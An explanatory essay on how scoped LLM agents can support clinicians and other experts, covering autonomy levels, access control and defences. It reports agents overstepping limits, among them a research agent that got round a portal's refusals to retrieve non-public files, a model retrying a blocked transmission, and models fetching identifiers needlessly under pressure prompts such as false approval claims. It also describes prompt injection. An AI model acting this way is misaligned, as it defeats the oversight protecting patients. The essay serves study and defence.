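# Whether narrowly scoped LLM agents can support expert decisions in healthcare and regulated work without replacing the expert

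## What a scoped workflow is, and what would count as replacing the expert

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Hospitals, banks, insurers and law firms now use these models for limited professional tasks, such as collecting case records, drafting a summary or recommendation, or filling in a form. A doctor, underwriter or lawyer then makes the decision. Whether the decision really stays with that person depends on details such as what the software is allowed to access or change, when the person steps in, and how much information and time they have at that point.

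An organisation can replace an expert by eliminating the job. It can also keep the expert on to sign decisions that the software actually makes. This second kind of replacement is harder to spot, and requiring a human signature does not prevent it.

### One discharge summary, step by step

An invented patient, a 74-year-old woman, has spent six days in hospital with pneumonia. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust based on a regular blood test called the INR. She is due to go home in the morning, and her family doctor will need a discharge summary that covers why she came in, what the team did, what medicines she takes now and what needs follow-up.

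At two in the morning, ordinary scheduling software lists the patients due for discharge and starts a job for each. The job instructs the language model to draft a summary in the hospital's format from that patient's record, and gives it a list of tools. A tool is a function in other software that the model can request by name. The tools here fetch the notes, fetch the medication list, fetch laboratory results and save a draft. The model only produces text, so to get the medication list it outputs a short structured request, known as a tool call, that names the function and the patient. The surrounding software checks the request against the job's permissions, runs it on the electronic health record (EHR, the hospital system that holds notes, results and orders) and adds the result to the text the model is working from.

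The model then chooses its next tool call. The notes mention a rise in creatinine, a sign of strained kidneys, so it fetches earlier kidney results. For another patient, it might fetch a scan report. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, similarly distinguishes systems that pursue a goal through many steps from chatbots that give one output for one prompt. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* points out that older hospital automation also differs from agents, because it runs fixed logic on structured inputs and cannot work from free-text notes.

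The whole sequence, from the scheduler to the physician, is a workflow. Its steps are largely fixed in advance, and the model does some of them while people or ordinary software do the others. The agent chooses which results to fetch, but it can't decide whether a physician sees the draft.

At twenty past two the agent saves its draft, a term that covers anything an agent hands to an expert and that is not yet in force. At five a nurse takes blood. The INR is too high, because an antibiotic has strengthened the warfarin, and at six the night doctor lowers the dose. The draft still carries the old one. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes this as a timing problem, which arises whenever an agent works in the background on a live record: the output can describe a patient "who no longer exists". At half past eight the ward physician opens the draft beside the record, notices the new order,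 corrects the dose, rewrites a sentence about the kidneys and signs. Her signature files the summary and sends it to the family doctor. (Stanford has piloted discharge summaries drafted by a language model.)

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, sort the functions of such an agent into planning, action, reflection and memory. In the example, planning is the step from "creatinine rose" to "fetch earlier values", and action is the tool call. Reflection would be a check of the draft for gaps and contradictions before the physician sees it. Memory is just the text of one night's job. In a later review, *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) no longer requires memory. The review also treats human oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a capability of the agent, which matters more for the physician. The hospital has to build a stop after the draft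 into the workflow, because nothing inside the agent makes it stop there.

### Scope, and where the person stands

The scope of an agent is the set of tasks, data and actions that its permissions cover, together with the conditions under which those permissions lapse. For the discharge agent a hospital might write it down like this:

- **Task:** draft discharge summaries for adult medical patients; no newborns, no psychiatric admissions, no answers to patients' questions.
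- **Data:** the present admission and the medication history of the one patient whose summary is due.
- **Action:** read the record and save a draft; no orders and no messages.
- **Duration:** access to the record ends when the job ends. The hospital's permission for the whole arrangement ends on a set date, or earlier if the vendor changes the model.

The American Medical Association's non-binding framework for agentic AI, released in October 2026, makes many of the same points. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, a practice should first name the function, the patient population and the setting, then weigh the evidence and the consequences of failure, and only then define the permitted scope of action. It should regularly revisit both the evidence and the permission.

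Duration is the part of a scope most easily left out. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a computer security guide, gives the most concrete treatment and recommends an expiry date for every grant of autonomy. After that date, an agent that had been acting alone goes back to asking for approval until a named person renews the grant. The guide also distinguishes authority (what the agent may do) from autonomy (how independently it may do it). An agent that may prepare any order in the hospital, but must wait for a signature on each one, has wide authority and little autonomy. Authority is narrow and autonomy high when an agent may send only one kind of reminder but sends it on its own.

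A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each case before the action takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The software company GitLab, in *Earn autonomy with evidence*, describes the move from the first to the second as a shift from reviewing each step to monitoring the whole and handling exceptions. The ward physician is in the loop, while a nurse who looks through a log of already sent reminders once a day is on the loop.

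Workflows that keep a person in the loop can differ in when that person sees the machine's answer. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a sequential arrangement, in which the clinician looks at the case before seeing the software's output, from a concurrent one, in which the output is there from the start. The discharge summary is a strong form of the concurrent arrangement. The physician starts from the agent's text and never writes her own version, so she has no first opinion to compare it with.

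### The five-level gradient

The distinction between "in" and "on" is too coarse for a hospital that wants to write permissions. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes five levels. At A0, informational support, the software only supplies information. At A1, it gives advice on a decision. At A2, human-confirmed execution, it prepares an action and a person releases it. At A3, bounded delegated action, it acts by itself within set limits. At A4, adaptive autonomous management, it runs a piece of care over time and adjusts what it does.

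The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the system starts to prepare things that can be executed, such as an order that needs only a click, but a person must give explicit, informed authorization for each case before release. At A3, the action takes effect without anyone approving that particular case at the time.

The unit that receives a level is a task and an action within the workflow where they occur. Four everyday tasks, placed by those definitions, show how much the setting matters:

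| Task | What happens before it takes effect | Level | A change of setting that moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a doctor's question about how two drugs interact | The doctor reads the answer; nothing else follows | A0 | A1, if the answer recommends a dose for a particular patient |
| Suggesting a warfarin dose for one patient | The doctor writes the order herself | A1 | A2, if the software fills in the order and waits for her click |
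| Drafting a discharge summary | A physician edits and signs; the signature sends it | A2 | A3, if summaries go out at noon unless somebody objects |
| Reminding a patient about a missed blood test | The message goes out under standing rules | A3 | A2, if a nurse approves each message |

The levels therefore apply to individual actions rather than to a whole product. Dinc and Ardic sketch a hypothetical agent for patients on warfarin that tracks INR values, looks for causes when they drift, raises alerts according to urgency and needs human consent before any dose change. Displaying the trend is A0, proposing a new dose is A1, and preparing an order that waits for consent is A2. Booking the next blood test without asking would be A3. An agent that adjusted the dose for months and revised its own plan along the way would reach A4. A vendor who calls the whole product "human in the loop" is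 describing at most one of these actions.

The numbering does not carry over to other schemes. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels. The highest, L3, is an agent that assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. That agent is A2 on Liu and Liu's gradient, which has two higher levels. In the security guide, L3 means acting alone within set limits.

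The level of autonomy also doesn't measure danger. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats autonomy and impact as separate axes. An agent can write an internal administrative summary and an explanation of consent for trial participants with the same degree of autonomy, but a mistake in the explanation is far more serious. Part of the difference is whether anyone can undo the action. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a companion viewpoint on machines that physically handle patients, breaks recoverability into four parts: whether people can detect a failure, whether they can interrupt it, whether they can reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences stay bounded. An unnecessary reminder does well on all four, but a wrong warfarin dose in a letter to a family doctor is hard to detect, since the patient may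 take it for weeks before a bleed reveals the mistake.

Liu and Liu attach two documents to the gradient. An "automation scope of practice" records an agent's permissions and the conditions under which it may operate, and an "autonomy safety case" ties each permission to evidence from the site where the agent is used and to the remaining risks. If the conditions supporting an action fail, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends it. This is still a proposal, and Liu and Liu say their worked examples illustrate the reasoning but establish nothing about safety. They add that others still have to test whether independent raters would assign the same levels. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, since a hospital may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2.

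In an opinion article, *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) propose the "AI Resident", a design for the middle of the gradient. They argue that fragmented systems and repetitive digital chores take clinicians' attention. The AI Resident is a bounded agent inside the existing workflow that follows a protocol to prepare low-risk packages of work, each linked to its sources, for a clinician to review. The packages look like A2, but the article also calls for supervision on the loop, which belongs to A3. The likeliest reading is that the agent gathers and prepares material unattended, while a person still approves what leaves the package. At high-risk transitions, the design adds "cognitive friction", a deliberate obstacle to quick approval. In the warfarin case, the screen might require the physician to type the current dose instead of accepting the one displayed.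 The article reports no trial of the idea.

### Formal and effective authority

Suppose the ward physician has forty summaries to sign before ten o'clock and clicks through them without reading them. She has formal authority, because hospital rules or a legal duty of oversight require her approval. But effective authority lies with whoever or whatever determines the outcome, which in this case is the drafts. Her approval doesn't meet the definition of A2, because it is neither informed nor specific to the patient. In practice the workflow is now A3, but without the limits and monitoring that a hospital would have demanded before openly granting A3.

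Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes the same slide at health insurers. An AI-assisted system queues thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex, check the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a time. The article supports the mechanism but doesn't report how often this happens, and Knight wrote it for CureIS Healthcare, a company with an interest in the problem. GitLab, another vendor, considers a checkpoint that nobody really uses worse than none, because it creates confidence where the system needs scrutiny.

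Moving the checkpoint can help. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* places human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions and warns against adding it as a nominal final review. For physical actions, Liu and Liu argue in their companion viewpoint that control belongs where intervention can still affect the outcome. A nurse who hears only afterward that a machine has turned a patient has no control over the turn. But position alone is not enough, since the hurried physician is at the right point in the workflow and still decides nothing. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* concludes that minimum conditions for meaningful human control should replace a simple human-in-the-loop requirement.

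A workable test is that an agent supports the expert on a given action if she can refuse its draft, can see the evidence behind it, and changes the outcome when the draft is wrong. If any of these conditions fails, the system has replaced her for that action, regardless of who signs the final version.

To be able to refuse a summary, the physician needs a reject button, time to write the summary herself, and a manager who does not count her rejections against her. If summaries go out at noon unless somebody objects, she can refuse only the ones she has reviewed by then.

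Seeing the evidence means that each statement links to the note or result it came from and shows when the agent fetched it. A physician who saw "Warfarin dose, read at 02:10" would have known to look for a newer order. Similarly, a nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* welcomed the idea of a system that coordinates the next steps automatically, but would still want to know what it had done.

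A hospital can check the first two conditions by inspecting the workflow, but it has to measure the third. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewing expert corrects. The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of correct drafts that she changes for the worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and physicians correct 60% of them, leaving 20. If they also spoil 2% of the 950 good drafts, they add 19 errors, and 39 wrong summaries leave the hospital, compared with 50 without review. If they spoil 4%, they add 38 errors, and the total rises to 58.

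In both cases the physicians pass the test, since they change the outcome when the draft is wrong. But in the second case, patients would have fared better without them. The test therefore shows who is deciding, but not whether the expert should be.

Examination scores cannot substitute for the third condition. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin, a research model from OpenEvidence, correctly answered all 660 questions of the MedQA medical-examination benchmark. The company added that such benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas in practice its tools assist a physician's judgment. Both d and f describe a physician together with a draft, so testing the model alone cannot measure either.

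### How far use has gone

Clinicians have taken up the lowest levels of the gradient very quickly. OpenEvidence also runs the most widely used AI platform for clinical questions in the United States, which cites published research in its answers. An October 2026 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, by researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, examined 271 million queries that 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, entered between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, as TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports, and the average user went from 18 queries a month to 39.5. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors. The figures do not show whether the answers were right or what the clinicians did with them.

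Physicians ask questions close to the decision itself. Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 38.8 million queries, 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Many fell outside the physician's own specialty, from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians. The emergency figure may be high partly because emergency patients come in with every kind of illness. Surgeons are the more telling case, since about 70% of their queries were on non-surgical topics.

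All of this is A0 or A1, where the software executes nothing. But a surgeon who asks how to adjust a diabetes drug knows less about it than an endocrinologist, and so is less able to catch a wrong answer. Liu and Liu record "decision influence" separately from the level for cases like this, because an answer can determine the decision even when the doctor writes every order by hand.

By contrast, most agents that act are still far from being used in patient care. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) finds early deployments concentrated in administrative workflows, with clinical uses expanding fast. Executives described the same pattern to Becker's Hospital Review. At Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, one agent sorted more than 150,000 computer-support tickets in five months. Another answers employees' human-resources questions, doing the work of about 40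 full-time posts by Intermountain's own estimate. Northwestern Medicine reported early success in administration, documentation support and coding, where it can tolerate some error, but described high-stakes clinical work as "in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth, in Arizona, had gone further, using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery. Its transformation chief reported that patients accepted them surprisingly well and that staff could care for more people, but HonorHealth was not yet extending them beyond the departments where they began.

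## What the agent may read, write and send

The discharge agent's written scope lets it read one patient's record and save a draft. To enforce that scope, hospital software must allow or refuse each request the agent makes for data. It can do this only if it can identify whom the agent is acting for, which patient the request concerns and what task the data is for.

### One request, from login to record

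Suppose the ward physician notices that the warfarin dose in the draft is out of date and, instead of correcting it by hand, asks the agent to fetch the current medication list.

The clinician's login establishes her identity in the record system, but not what the agent may do for her. Her session therefore issues the agent a token, a digital credential that identifies her, the patient and the kinds of data the agent may fetch, and that expires after a few minutes. OAuth, a widely used standard for this, lets a program act for a user without holding her password. SMART on FHIR applies OAuth to health records. FHIR is the standard format and interface through which software reads and writes those records. *EHRSummarizer* (Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues, 2026), a design for software that summarises patient records, leaves authorization to mechanisms of this kind.

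The model then outputs its tool call, which a policy check intercepts before it reaches the record. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A gatekeeper program holds the request and passes it to a second program, the decision point. The decision point looks up the hospital's rules and the facts they depend on, such as the physician's role or the patient's consent, and returns "permit" or "deny". The gatekeeper enforces the decision. No language model takes part in this check, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer.

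Permission to query a record does not limit how much data the query returns. In EHRSummarizer, software queries a predetermined set of record types and gives the model a compact package instead of the whole chart. This is safer than telling the model to ignore what it doesn't need, because text that never reaches the model cannot appear in its output or influence its next step. But a filter that is too narrow also causes errors. In FHIR, a medication order does not prove that the patient takes the drug, and separate record types hold what the pharmacy dispensed and what the nurses gave. An agent allowed to read only orders could list a drug as current after the patient had stopped taking it.

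Finally, the software runs the call and returns the result. Kazemzadeh and colleagues propose labelling each kind of data as present, queried but empty, unavailable at this site, failed, or not queried. Without these labels, a patient with no allergies looks the same as a patient whose allergy query timed out. They have shown a prototype on synthetic and test records but report no clinical results. They all work for private companies.

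### Whose access the agent uses

An agent run scheduled for two in the morning is harder to authorize because no physician is logged in. Many organisations run such jobs through a service account, a login that belongs to the software. A shared service account needs access to the records of every patient the agent might serve. Unless another control checks who started the job, a clerk who can start the agent can use it to obtain records they are not allowed to open directly.

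The alternative is to give the agent a particular clinician's access. This keeps the agent out of anything she cannot open, but it also lets the agent write orders, amend notes and look up other patients, as she can. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that hospitals designed clinicians' access roles for a person who reads and thinks before acting, whereas software can chain actions across several applications faster than anyone can review them.

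Hospitals seem to give agents access through both clinicians' delegated identities and service accounts. Brinsa reports on a September 2026 survey by Imprivata, which sells identity and access software. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 leaders of US healthcare organisations for it. In clinical workflows, 35% ran agents under a clinician's delegated identity, 16% used service accounts alone and 46% used a mixture.

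*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the unexpired permissions shared by every person and agent in the chain of delegation, so delegating a task never expands authority. Suppose a physician may read, draft, order and send, and her agent may read and draft. When acting for her, the agent may only read and draft. If it passes the formatting to a second agent that may draft and send, the second agent may only draft, because the first had no permission to send. Tallam works for the software company Kamiwaza and has tested the core of the policy engine, but not a full system with a live agent.

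The rules in the policy check can also differ in how much they take into account. Role-based permission depends on a person's job, so ward physicians, for example, may open the records of patients on their ward. It is easy to administer, but an agent that runs under a role gets everything the role allows. Attribute-based permission adds facts about the user, the record and the situation, such as whether the physician is treating this patient today. Muslim and Grégoire consider roles too coarse to accommodate the wishes of individual patients. Attributes allow finer distinctions, but consent instructions can start, expire and conflict with one another, so Muslim and Grégoire propose checking each new instruction against the existing ones before it takes effect. They also provide an emergency override, known as "breaking the glass", which opens only the parts of the record relevant to the patient's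 condition. They have tested all this in simulation.

Purpose-bound permission ties access to a task. In the version by Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, a grant lists:

- who holds it
- the purpose
- the kinds of data the holder may handle
- the operations allowed
- the destinations the data may go to
- how many times the holder may delegate further
- whether someone has revoked it

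A request must satisfy every part of the agent's grant. The discharge agent's grant would let it read one patient's clinical data and save it only to the drafts folder. The agent could read the patient's medication list, but an attempt to move it to the billing department would fail because the grant doesn't include that destination. When an agent delegates part of its task, the new grant can only be narrower, and revoking the original grant also revokes every grant derived from it.

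The protection comes from limits the hospital sets in advance on which data an agent may use for each purpose and where it may send them. The stated purpose protects little by itself, since an agent could claim any purpose in its request.

### What "minimum necessary" requires

The US privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, already restricts reading more health information than a task needs. It covers protected health information, which is roughly any health information that identifies a patient. According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, organisations must take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the minimum necessary for the purpose.

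The standard does not apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives information for treatment. For internal use, a hospital must write policies that name the classes of staff who need access, the categories of information they need and the conditions for access. It doesn't have to review each use. It may give doctors and nurses involved in treatment the entire record, as needed, if the policy explicitly says so and justifies it.

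The hospital's role-based policy governs what the agent may read for the discharge summary, and it may well permit the whole chart. The letter to the family doctor is a disclosure for treatment, so the minimum necessary standard does not cover it. The standard would apply if the hospital sent the same record to an insurer to get paid. If an outside company runs the model for the hospital, their contract cannot authorize the company to use patient information in ways that would break the privacy rule if the hospital did the same, according to HHS's FAQ *Minimum Necessary*.

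HHS last revised the main guidance in April 2003, when only people opened charts. A physician with access to a 300-page record reads the few pages she has time for, but an agent with the same access can read every page, for every patient on the ward, every night. A hospital may therefore decide to require a reason for each tool call as well as a role that permits it. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) uses this per-call necessity as its yardstick and states clearly that it is a stricter rule an institution may choose, not a legal test.

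The objection to per-call necessity is that nobody knows in advance what a case will require. The discharge agent looked up earlier kidney results only because the notes mentioned a rise in creatinine. If it had needed to prove those results were relevant before seeing the notes, it would have missed them. The objection is much weaker for direct identifiers. No kidney question depends on the patient's social security number, so a hospital can strictly limit access to such identifiers with little clinical harm.

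### The silent-access study

Lee and colleagues tested whether agents follow the stricter rule for identifiers. They gave five language models three tools for retrieving the records of 100 synthetic patients. The first tool returned clinical information and the second returned laboratory results, both without names or dates. The third returned direct identifiers, including the name, address and social security number. These identifiers were made-up markers, called canaries, that software could search for in the model's answer.

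In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call, then wrote its answer from what they returned, with no further calls allowed. A trial counted as silent access if the model called the identifier tool for a task that didn't need it and no marker appeared in the answer, so anyone who checked only the answer would have missed the call.

Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers. The other four, such as looking up a record number, did. The researchers varied the instructions across four boundary levels:

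- a prompt that told the model to use every tool
- a prompt with no privacy instruction
- an instruction to open identifiers only when strictly necessary
- a full institutional policy that marked the identifier tool as restricted

The request also came in seven versions, one plain and six that applied pressure, for example by claiming an emergency, telling the model to ignore privacy rules or falsely saying that someone had approved every tool call. Three models were tested on five wordings of all this and two on one wording, for a total of 374,000 trials.

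The table shows those three models' results on the tasks that needed no identifiers, in the original wording. The first two columns exclude the level where the model was told to use every tool.

| Model | Unnecessary identifier calls | Silent access | Silent access under the full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |

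Stricter instructions greatly reduced unnecessary identifier calls. When the prompt told these models to use every tool, they made such calls in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials, depending on the model. Under the full policy, the range was 1.3% to 6.7%. But 48% to 93% of the remaining unnecessary calls left no marker in the answer.

The other two models did better. GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls in 20.9% of trials when told to use every tool, in 0.5% with no privacy instruction, and in none under either restriction. Claude Opus 4.8 made none under any of the instructions. However, when told to open identifiers only when strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the identifier calls that the other four tasks required.

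Six of the seven requests were designed to provoke the problem, so these percentages don't estimate how often a hospital would see it. With the plain request, silent access disappeared under both restrictions. Under the full policy, it occurred only when requests told the model to ignore the rules or fetch the full record first, or claimed approval. The false claim of approval was the most effective overall. Even excluding the level that invited every call, it produced unnecessary calls in 43% to 76% of trials. This is worrying for a hospital because a hurried clinician, not just an attacker, might easily write that everything is approved and the agent should pull the whole chart.

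The extra access also seems to have brought no benefit. Another model graded the answers on a four-point scale and was not told which trials had used the identifier tool. Its grades showed no overall difference in completeness. This comparison was exploratory, and a second grading model showed only fair agreement with the first.

The test server answered every request, so the study measures what the models request when nothing is refused. The researchers didn't consult clinicians when deciding which tasks needed identifiers. Their search for markers could miss paraphrases, so the silent-access figures are upper limits. Real notes also mix names and clinical facts in the same paragraph, so a hospital can't separate them as neatly as the three tools did. Settings differed between models, so the table is a poor guide to which one to buy.

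Brinsa recounts a June 2026 incident outside the laboratory. An OpenAI research agent studying Australian medicine spending was repeatedly refused access by a government statistics portal, then found another way in and retrieved non-public files.

### Hostile text and borrowed authority

In that study the pressure came from the user, but it can also come from the data. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding text in a document, which the agent then reads and follows as an instruction. Hospital records include referral letters, patients' messages and scanned forms from outside the hospital, and any of these could contain such text.

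The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Someone who writes a letter to the hospital has no access to the record, but the agent that reads the letter does. If the letter can get the agent to act, its writer can use the agent's access. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, and it is much older than language models. A clerk who uses a shared service account to get forbidden records exploits the same weakness without hiding instructions in a document.

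Tran-Truong and colleagues describe three failures that can occur when agents hand work to one another. An agent may send data to a destination outside the task, create a helper with wider access than its own, or continue acting after the user has cancelled the job. They planted hostile instructions in 45 simulated office workflows to test how often models would propose the attacker's intended action. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, did so in 42 and 44 workflows respectively. Both are far weaker than the models hospitals would now use, so the rates don't carry over to those models. In a longer test, though, Qwen2.5-7B tried the same forbidden transmission again after the monitor had refused it, so a refusal during a task does not ensure that an agent gives up the goal.

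Leaks are harder to prevent when each call is permitted on its own. In Tallam's example, an agent reads confidential content early in a session and later sends a message outside the organisation, which together can amount to a leak. Ordinary policy checks miss this because they evaluate each request separately. Tallam proposes a check that tracks the session and, once the agent has read certain material, blocks outside messages for the rest of it.

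Keeping a record of the session does not help when the agent can infer the secret from information it is allowed to read. Suppose a patient has asked that her HIV diagnosis be hidden from most staff. An agent barred from opening the diagnosis may still have access to her medication list and clinic appointments, which together reveal it. Blocking either would seriously weaken the discharge summary, which needs the medication list most. The hospital can only decide which disclosure concerns it more and have someone check whether the summary implies the diagnosis.

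### Defences outside the model, and their cost

Unlike an instruction in the prompt, which works only as long as the model follows it, a check outside the model works regardless of what the model has read. But it can also block legitimate work. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured both effects in five office workflows, including contract summaries, calendar scheduling and code review. They used scripted agents so that only the defence varied.

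With no defence, 73% of the attacked runs leaked data. A monitor that blocked any output containing the secret stopped every leak, but it let only 20% of the legitimate tasks finish. In four of the five workflows, the legitimate task was to pass confidential content to the user or into an internal calendar or note. The same monitor would be useless for discharge summaries, which consist almost entirely of confidential content.

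A fixed list of permitted destinations cut leaks to 20% and blocked no legitimate task. DelegateGuard had the same overall figures and did better than the list only in two special situations, when an agent tried to deliver its work after the user had cancelled the task and when an agent moved the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard stopped all ten of these attempts, while the list stopped none. Each check took one or two millionths of a second, which is a negligible delay.

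All of DelegateGuard's remaining leaks came through code review, where the permitted destination was a public comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a check cannot prevent such leaks if it considers the holder, purpose, kind of data and destination, but not the content. It has to treat a harmless message and one that contains a secret the same way if everything else about them matches, so when it permits the first, it also permits the second. The same problem arises when a discharge letter is sent through a permitted route. The check can confirm that the letter is going to the right practice, but it can't detect a psychiatric history that the practice doesn't need, so someone has to read the letter.

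The monitor also enforces any mistakes in the grant. When the researchers added a single external destination "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they left out the permission to transmit, all 45 legitimate runs failed. A monitor controls only the actions that pass through it, so an agent with its own route to the internet can bypass it.

Lee and colleagues tested three gates on the narrower question of whether a call is necessary. Each gate permitted or blocked 5,188 identifier calls, proposed by DeepSeek V4 Pro under the full policy, before they ran. When DeepSeek judged its own proposals, it let through 0.9% of the unnecessary calls and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 let through none of the unnecessary calls and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors, but it used the same labels the researchers used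 to score the results, so it could hardly have made any. The two models also had the criterion behind those labels, so a hospital with less clearly defined tasks should expect more mistakes.

The discharge agent does only one kind of task, so a fixed rule is enough. The hospital can withhold the identifier tool and let ordinary software print the patient's name and address on the finished summary. Names in the free-text notes will still reach the agent. A hospital that doesn't want an outside company's model to see patient data can also split the work, as *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does, so that the outside model guides the reasoning and a local model handles the patient's actual values.

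### A permission table for the discharge agent

These choices give the discharge agent a short list of permissions. The last column shows what enforces each one if the model does not follow its instructions.

| | What the agent may do | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Notes, results, allergies and medication records from the present admission, plus the medication history, for one patient | The policy check compares patient, data type and expiry time at every call |
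| Draft | Compose the summary, with the source and time of each statement | The drafting software rejects statements without a source |
| Write | Save the text to that patient's drafts folder | The save tool cannot reach orders, signed notes or other charts |
| Send | Nothing | The agent has no sending tool; the physician's signature sends the summary to an address from the hospital's directory |
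| Never | Place orders, open other patients' records, use the emergency override, start other agents or extend its own access | The tools do not exist for this job, and the policy check denies anything not listed |

Reading and writing have separate rows because record systems often let users do both in the same window, and a clinician's login usually covers both. Brinsa makes the same distinction for insurance paperwork, where permission to prepare a request for treatment approval does not include permission to submit it.

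The address in the "Send" row comes from the directory, not the draft. If the agent supplied it, hostile text in a referral letter could change where the summary goes, and a physician focused on the medical content might not check the address. The emergency override belongs under "Never" because writing discharge summaries doesn't require emergency access, and a clinician can open the record herself if the patient deteriorates.

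A table like this will sometimes block something the agent needs, such as a scan report from an earlier admission. Lee and colleagues recommend letting staff override a refusal and logging each override, because staff who can't override a block have a reason to work around it. For the discharge agent, the physician could approve the one extra document for that patient and that job only.

### Access that outlives its reason

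An incident at an Ontario hospital shows what can happen when access has no expiry date. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes the incident.

Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes how an AI tool recorded a hospital meeting that its user did not attend. The user, a physician, had left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser did not remove him from the invitation to a recurring online meeting about liver patients. He had used his personal email address for the meeting, contrary to hospital policy. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings, on his own device. It found the meeting link in his personal calendar, joined on 23 September and recorded the doctors discussing seven patients.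 It then emailed a summary and access to the transcript to the people on the invitation.

Otter.ai barely counts as an agent in the sense used here, since it followed a calendar and had few choices to make. The incident involved no attack. The link still worked fifteen months after the reason for it had ended, which did no visible harm until software began using the link automatically.

The cleanup was slow and incomplete. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office found that the hospital should have asked the company itself. Lawyers advising on such tools now routinely ask whether the vendor keeps recordings after producing the transcript, as in Aird & Berlis'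 *The Rise of AI Scribes*.

The hospital blocked transcription tools on its own network, retrained staff and told them to remove unapproved tools from meetings. The network block would probably not have stopped this tool, which joined from outside through a former employee's calendar. Two of the commissioner's recommendations address that route: an audit of how the hospital withdraws access, including calendar invitations, when people leave, and a virtual lobby where the host admits each participant by hand. Automatic revocation of the kind Tran-Truong and colleagues propose would not have helped, because the invitation was a link in a private calendar and not part of the system.

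The tool had no approval from the hospital, and that seems to be common. In the Imprivata survey, 72% of the healthcare leaders said that people in their organisation at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. That figure is a share of leaders rather than of deployments, and many of the tools may not be agents. Imprivata sells a remedy for the problem, and Brinsa notes that its report ends with a product pitch and gives no response rate, recruitment method or questionnaire. In the same survey, 86% were fairly confident that they could fully control what agents do today. Reports of unapproved tools were most frequent, at 73%, where a chief AI officer led AI strategy, compared with 44% under a chief information security officer. Imprivata suggests that leaders whose whole job is AI may find more of the unapproved tools already in use.

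## How a draft is prepared and checked before the expert sees it

An agent with the right permissions can still write a bad summary. Before the physician opens the draft, a careful workflow selects records, retrieves any outside evidence the task needs, writes the text, checks it against the sources, attaches citations, tests it against fixed rules and lays out the result on screen. Each step catches some errors and misses others, and any errors that remain reach the physician.

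### Selecting records and evidence

A long chart holds far more text than a summary needs, so the relevant notes have to be selected. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave GPT-4o the latest note of each type from the patient's last admission and had it pick those relevant to the new complaint. The software recorded each selection so people could later see what the model had read. But the model never received notes from older admissions, and a later step that works only from the selected notes can't detect that an older one is missing. With the researchers' first prompts, the model also attributed past events to the current visit.

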